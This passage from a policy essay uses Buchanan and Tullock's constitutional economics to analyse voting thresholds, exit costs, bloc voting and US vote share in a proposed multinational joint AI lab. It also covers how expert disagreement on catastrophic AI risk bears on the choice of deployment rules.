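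The halting rule also affects whether a state would join. With the original halting costs, thresholds of seven to deploy and three to halt give each member a total cost of 35.1. A state that expected to lose 45 on its own, counting both kinds of decision, would join. With the higher halting costs, the lowest possible total is 56.8, with both thresholds at six, and the same state would stay out. It might still join if members voted together on deployments but each state decided for itself whether to halt training in its own data centres.

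A member can also leave after joining. Munger and Vanberg note that any voting rule is less worrying when people can leave easily, because they do not have to put up with bad decisions. The cost of leaving a joint lab therefore limits how much the other members can impose on any one of them. If a halt costs a state €200 million a month and leaving would cost it €1.2 billion, the state should consider leaving once it expects the halt to last more than six months.

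This gives some members a veto that the charter does not mention. Rae observes that a group needs no rule to enforce consensus when any member's departure would deny the others the benefits of cooperation. His examples include cartels, alliances between roughly equal countries and the European Economic Community after 1966. Countries can usually avoid the problem by coercing people who disobey, tolerating small defections or finding other partners. A joint lab could hardly coerce a government, but it could keep spare computing capacity in several countries so that no single departure would close it.

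A threat to leave is also less useful if the departing state cannot take a working system with it. Forethought's proposal to divide encrypted model weights among the founders would help, because no state could decrypt them alone. The charter could also require a notice period during which the lab's decisions would still bind the departing member. With 90 days' notice, a state could not escape a 30-day halt by leaving.

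## Does the model fit a few unequal states with uncertain estimates?

A state that could easily leave a joint lab has an advantage before anyone signs the charter, because the others need it more than it needs them. Buchanan and Tullock's model assumes that no member has much of this kind of advantage. *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* sets three conditions: members cannot predict at the constitutional stage which side of later votes they will be on, nothing about them makes a permanent coalition likely, and no group is already so dominant that it would lose power by treating the others as equals.

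Buchanan and Tullock argue that even selfish members should choose rules that are good for everyone when they don't yet know which rules will help them, like players agreeing on the rules of a game. They admit that their model has "little relevance" to a society divided into fixed groups, one of which starts with a clear advantage. But members don't have to be alike, as long as they can move between groups and coalitions do not last.

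### A state that can foresee its own votes

If the United States belonged to the lab, it could predict many of its own votes. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, Associated Press, 2026) reports that President Trump has resisted slowing AI development because China might gain an advantage. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) quotes the US Treasury secretary as saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". A government with this view can expect to support most deployments and oppose most halts.

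Buchanan and Tullock thought such a member would still rarely push for rules that favoured itself. It would have to know which issues were coming, how the group would decide some of them under the generally best rule, and that it would dislike the results. Another rule would have to suit it better on those issues, by enough to outweigh any losses on all the others, and every other member would have to accept that rule. Buchanan and Tullock expected most of these requirements to be met often, but not the last two, because a member would need to be almost omniscient to weigh up all the other issues, and the other members would have no reason to agree to its privileges.

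Both obstacles are smaller in a joint lab. A country's constitution covers everything from schools to policing, so a rule that helps a group on one issue may hurt it on many others. A lab's members vote on only one technology, so the leading state has less reason to fear that a rule will hurt it unexpectedly. The other members may also agree to its privileges if they have no good alternative. Forethought warns that countries left out of an American AGI project would risk "total disempowerment" at worst. Eight governments facing that prospect might sign a charter that gives the United States 52% of the votes. Signing would show that they prefer the charter to exclusion, which is a much weaker endorsement than Buchanan and Tullock had in mind.

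The other states have some bargaining power. Forethought wants several democracies to form a coalition before they negotiate with Washington, and suggests that countries in the chip supply chain could threaten to withhold equipment. This coalition would violate one of Buchanan and Tullock's conditions but help meet another by making the leading state less dominant.

A coalition that lasts after the signing could do more harm. Five of Forethought's nine founding states already share intelligence. Suppose, for simplicity, that all nine have equal votes, deployment requires six votes, and each state has an even chance of favouring a release. The table shows what happens if those five always vote together and the other four vote independently.

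| Member | A release passes against its wishes | Others block a release it wants |
|---|---|---|
| Any state, with no bloc | 7% | 32% |
| A state in the bloc of five | 0% | 3% |
| A state outside the bloc | 22% | 25% |

The bloc triples the risk of an unwanted release for the four outsiders. They would need a threshold of eight to bring that risk back below 7%, while the bloc's members would be satisfied with six. The five governments would not agree on everything. For example, Australia planned new penalties for AI companies after the Medicare breach, while Washington has largely resisted binding rules. But even a bloc that votes together only on the most important releases would matter, because the most is at stake in those releases.

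### What a shared danger changes

The leading state's interests are harder to predict because it might lose its lead and might itself be harmed by a catastrophe caused by AI. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, warns that AI development could accelerate beyond anyone's ability to control the resulting systems, and adds that the size of the acceleration is hard to predict.

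Foreign policy experts also disagree about who will be able to build frontier AI in 2035. Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that 46% expected only a few actors to have this ability, while 54% expected it to spread to dozens of states and other groups. A government that took the forecast of wider spread seriously might want a charter that protects states without a lead, in case it became one of them.

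States that face the same risk from a release can still vote differently if they would gain different amounts from it. In an invented example, a release has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that would cost each of nine states €1 trillion, so each expects to lose €1 billion. The leading state would earn €3 billion from the release and the other eight €500 million each. The leader therefore expects a net gain of €2 billion and votes yes, while each of the others expects a net loss of €500 million and votes no.

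If every state were equally likely to be the leader by the time of the vote, each could expect to earn about €780 million, less than it could expect to lose. All nine would then want a charter that blocked such releases. But today's leader should want a charter that allows them if it thinks it has more than a 20% chance of keeping its lead.

How long the charter lasts also matters. Forethought's draft treaty is interim. Its members would replace it within five years of developing AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. If the treaty lasted until 2045, the United States would hold five more presidential elections under it, and some of the winners might be more worried about AI than the current government. But if AGI arrived in 2030, the members would rewrite their voting rules soon after finding out who had gained most from it. Buchanan and Tullock would have considered that one of the worst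 times to do so, because they thought people agree on rules more easily when they don't yet know whom the rules will favor.

### Fifty-two percent of the votes

Under Forethought's proposal, the United States has 52% of the votes. It can carry simple-majority decisions alone, so it faces no external costs from them and doesn't have to bargain over them. It can also block any decision that needs two-thirds of the votes, since the others have at most 48% combined. The other founders can block a deployment only if four of them vote together.

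The next table again assumes that each founder independently has a 50% chance of favouring a proposal. It also assumes that when the United States and at least five other founders agree, later joiners supply any missing vote share.

| Rule | Founder | A proposal passes against its wishes | A proposal it wants fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority of vote share | United States | 0% | 0% |
| Simple majority of vote share | Any other | 25% | 25% |
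| Two-thirds of vote share and six founders | United States | 0% | 32% |
| Two-thirds of vote share and six founders | Any other | 6% | 38% |

New Zealand and the United States have different cost curves under the same rule, so the best threshold for one may be bad for the other. The gap widens if the United States favours proposals more often than the other founders do. If it favoured nine in ten, another founder would lose 45% of simple-majority decisions and 10% of deployment decisions.

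Bargaining power is unequal too. The United States needs any five of the other eight founders, so if one asks for too much, the United States can turn to another. No other member can replace the United States, so it can hold out for concessions on every major decision, even without a unanimity rule. Those concessions are decision costs for the other members but a benefit to the United States.

The two-thirds requirement may also protect the founders other than the United States much more or much less than it seems to, because Forethought does not specify how to count shares that carry no vote. Those eight founders hold 15% between them, or just under 2% each if they invest equally. With the United States, they hold 67%, barely more than two-thirds.

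| How the charter counts votes | US share | What the two-thirds requirement means |
|---|---|---|
| All equity counts, but only founders can vote so far | 52% | All nine founders must agree |
| Only the founders' shares count | 78% | The US can meet it alone |
| Companies buy the 23% on sale, and only countries' shares count | 67.5% | The US can meet it alone |
| Countries buy the 23%, and all equity counts | 52% | The US needs 14.7 points more |

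Under two of these readings, the United States could deploy a system alone if the charter followed the draft treaty, which omits the six-founder requirement. The smaller founders should therefore spend more effort on adding that requirement to the treaty than on raising the threshold from two-thirds to three-quarters.

### Governments vote, but citizens bear the losses

Buchanan and Tullock model individuals who choose rules for themselves, but in a joint lab governments choose, and a government may not count all of its citizens' losses. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts who was most vulnerable to 24 kinds of AI risk and who was most responsible for addressing them. The experts rated AI users and the wider public highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all of the risks, but at most moderately responsible. They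 assigned most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues call this a moral hazard, meaning that those who could prevent the harm do not bear most of it.

If a government counted only 40% of its citizens' losses in the deployment example, its best threshold would drop from six votes to five. Even unanimity would not fully protect citizens, because a minister can agree to something that will harm other people. A government might trade its vote for a data centre in a marginal constituency and leave hospital patients across the country to bear the risk. If all nine governments ignore the same losses, a higher threshold adds delay without adding much caution. A charter could instead require a national parliament's approval before a government votes for a major deployment, although members of parliament also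 want data centres in their constituencies.

American polling gives some evidence of a gap between the public and the government. In the poll that Ortutay and Sanders describe, 64% of US adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought too slowly. About eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. The US government has put more emphasis on competing with China.

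This doesn't show that American citizens would vote against any particular deployment. They may also overestimate or underestimate its risks. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026), members of the public put the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 at 35%, while the median expert put it at 62%. People who want AI to slow down may be thinking more about their jobs than about disasters. A government that overrules them may be neglecting their interests, or it may have information they lack.

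### If the harm is larger than expected

Even a government that represented its citizens perfectly would have to guess the size of the harm. The next table shows the total cost at each threshold when the external costs in the deployment example are multiplied by 1, 2, 10 and 20 and decision costs stay the same. The lowest totals are in bold.

| Votes needed | External costs × 1 | × 2 | × 10 | × 20 |
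|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | **19.0** | 30.1 | 119.0 | 230.1 |
| 7 | 19.6 | **24.5** | 64.0 | 113.4 |
| 8 | 26.2 | 27.4 | **37.3** | 49.7 |
| 9 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | **40.0** |

Six votes are best if the multiplier is between about 0.47 and 1.09, seven up to 2.8, eight up to 12.2, and unanimity above that. Raising the original estimate by 10% is enough to move the best threshold from six to seven. Later moves take much larger increases, because requiring eight votes already spares the member most of the external costs.

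A member could also give external costs more weight without expecting any more harm. Brennan (2012) argues in *Politics-as-exchange and The Calculus of Consent* that people take on decision costs voluntarily, while others impose external costs on them. If coercion is bad in itself, simply adding the two is a mistake, and the best threshold should be closer to unanimity. Brennan also gives an economist's reply that a member who dislikes coercion can include this dislike in its estimates, so giving external costs extra weight would count it twice. The distinction between voluntary and imposed costs is also less clear in a joint lab, where decision costs include the loss of useful systems that a minority blocks. If four states vote against a medical system, a state that has to go without it as a result does not take on that loss voluntarily.

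### How far apart are the experts?

The experts' estimates of catastrophic risk differ by much more than a factor of 20. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly by 2030. For a catastrophe by 2030, the medians were 0.08% and 1%. If external costs rose fivefold, as the estimates for 2100 do, the best threshold would move from six to eight.

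Medians don't show how much individual forecasters disagree. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an earlier project involving 22 people with opposing views. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%, about 170 times lower. The organisers chose these people because they disagreed, so the gap is larger than it would be between two typical experts. But forecasts of human extinction from AI by 2100 varied even more in a 2022 forecasting tournament, where the middle 90% ran from about one in a million to 37%, according to a reader's comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*.

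UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI. Existential threats were not their main concern. This finding is a useful corrective to surveys of people who specialise in AI risk, but it is not an estimate of the risk, because a researcher can worry most about misinformation and still see a 5% chance of extinction.

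The experts agree more about smaller disasters. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent prediction record, gave a 70% chance of the event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, close to the experts' 62%. Saeri and colleagues similarly found that their experts disagreed most about how likely the worst outcomes were, even after three rounds in which they saw one another's reasons and could revise their answers. Buchanan and Tullock expected members to disagree about costs at the constitutional stage but thought that reasonable discussion could settle such differences, which it apparently hasn't yet done for catastrophic AI risk.

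How much this matters for the threshold depends on what share of external costs comes from catastrophes. Suppose a sceptical member of the lab starts with external costs of 100, 1 of which comes from catastrophes. A concerned member puts the chance of catastrophe 167 times higher and agrees about everything else, so its external costs start at 266, and it wants to require seven votes instead of the sceptic's six. If catastrophes account for 10 of the sceptic's 100, the concerned member's costs start at about 1,760, and it wants to require all nine votes.

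Neither member can take these figures directly from a survey, because the forecasts cover all AI systems over many years and the vote is about one lab's releases. If the concerned member thinks most of the danger comes from other labs, it could share the sceptic's threshold while disagreeing about nearly everything else.

### Choosing a threshold without measuring the curves

A member only has to decide which range the multiplier falls into, not its exact value, and the range for eight votes is wide. In the table, the cost with eight votes is at most 10 above that of the best choice under any of the four multipliers. With six votes it can be 190 above, and with nine votes 21 above. A member that doesn't know which multiplier is right could therefore reasonably choose eight.

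If it can attach probabilities to the columns, it should use the average multiplier, because total costs rise in a straight line with the multiplier. Suppose it is 90% sure that the original estimate is right and sees a 10% chance that the harm is 20 times larger. The average is then 2.9, which narrowly makes eight votes the best choice, two more than under the original estimate. The answer therefore depends heavily on the worst cases, where the experts disagree most.

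Decision costs are uncertain too. If blocking a release meant losing a very valuable medicine, decision costs might be four times as high as in the example. Five votes would then be best if external costs stayed the same. Choosing eight is safe only for a member that is much less sure about external costs than about decision costs.

Comparisons between decisions are more reliable than any single threshold. In the earlier example of damage from a flawed system, publishing the weights had eight times the expected cost of offering the system as a service. If the member calculates that the best threshold for the service is six votes, it will calculate eight for the weights. If it has overestimated all the harms by a factor of three, the best thresholds are actually five and seven. If it has underestimated them by half, they are seven and nine. In each case, the lab should require about two more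 votes to publish the weights than to offer the service, assuming that the bargaining costs are the same.

The model can also help members with different estimates agree on the charter. Suppose the leading state thinks the external costs are half those in the original example, while a cautious state thinks they are ten times as high. Raising the deployment threshold from six to eight would leave the leading state about 12 worse off by its own estimate and the cautious state about 82 better off by its own. If the units are money, the cautious state could pay a larger share of the lab's bills in return for the higher threshold, and the leading state could accept without believing the cautious state's estimate.
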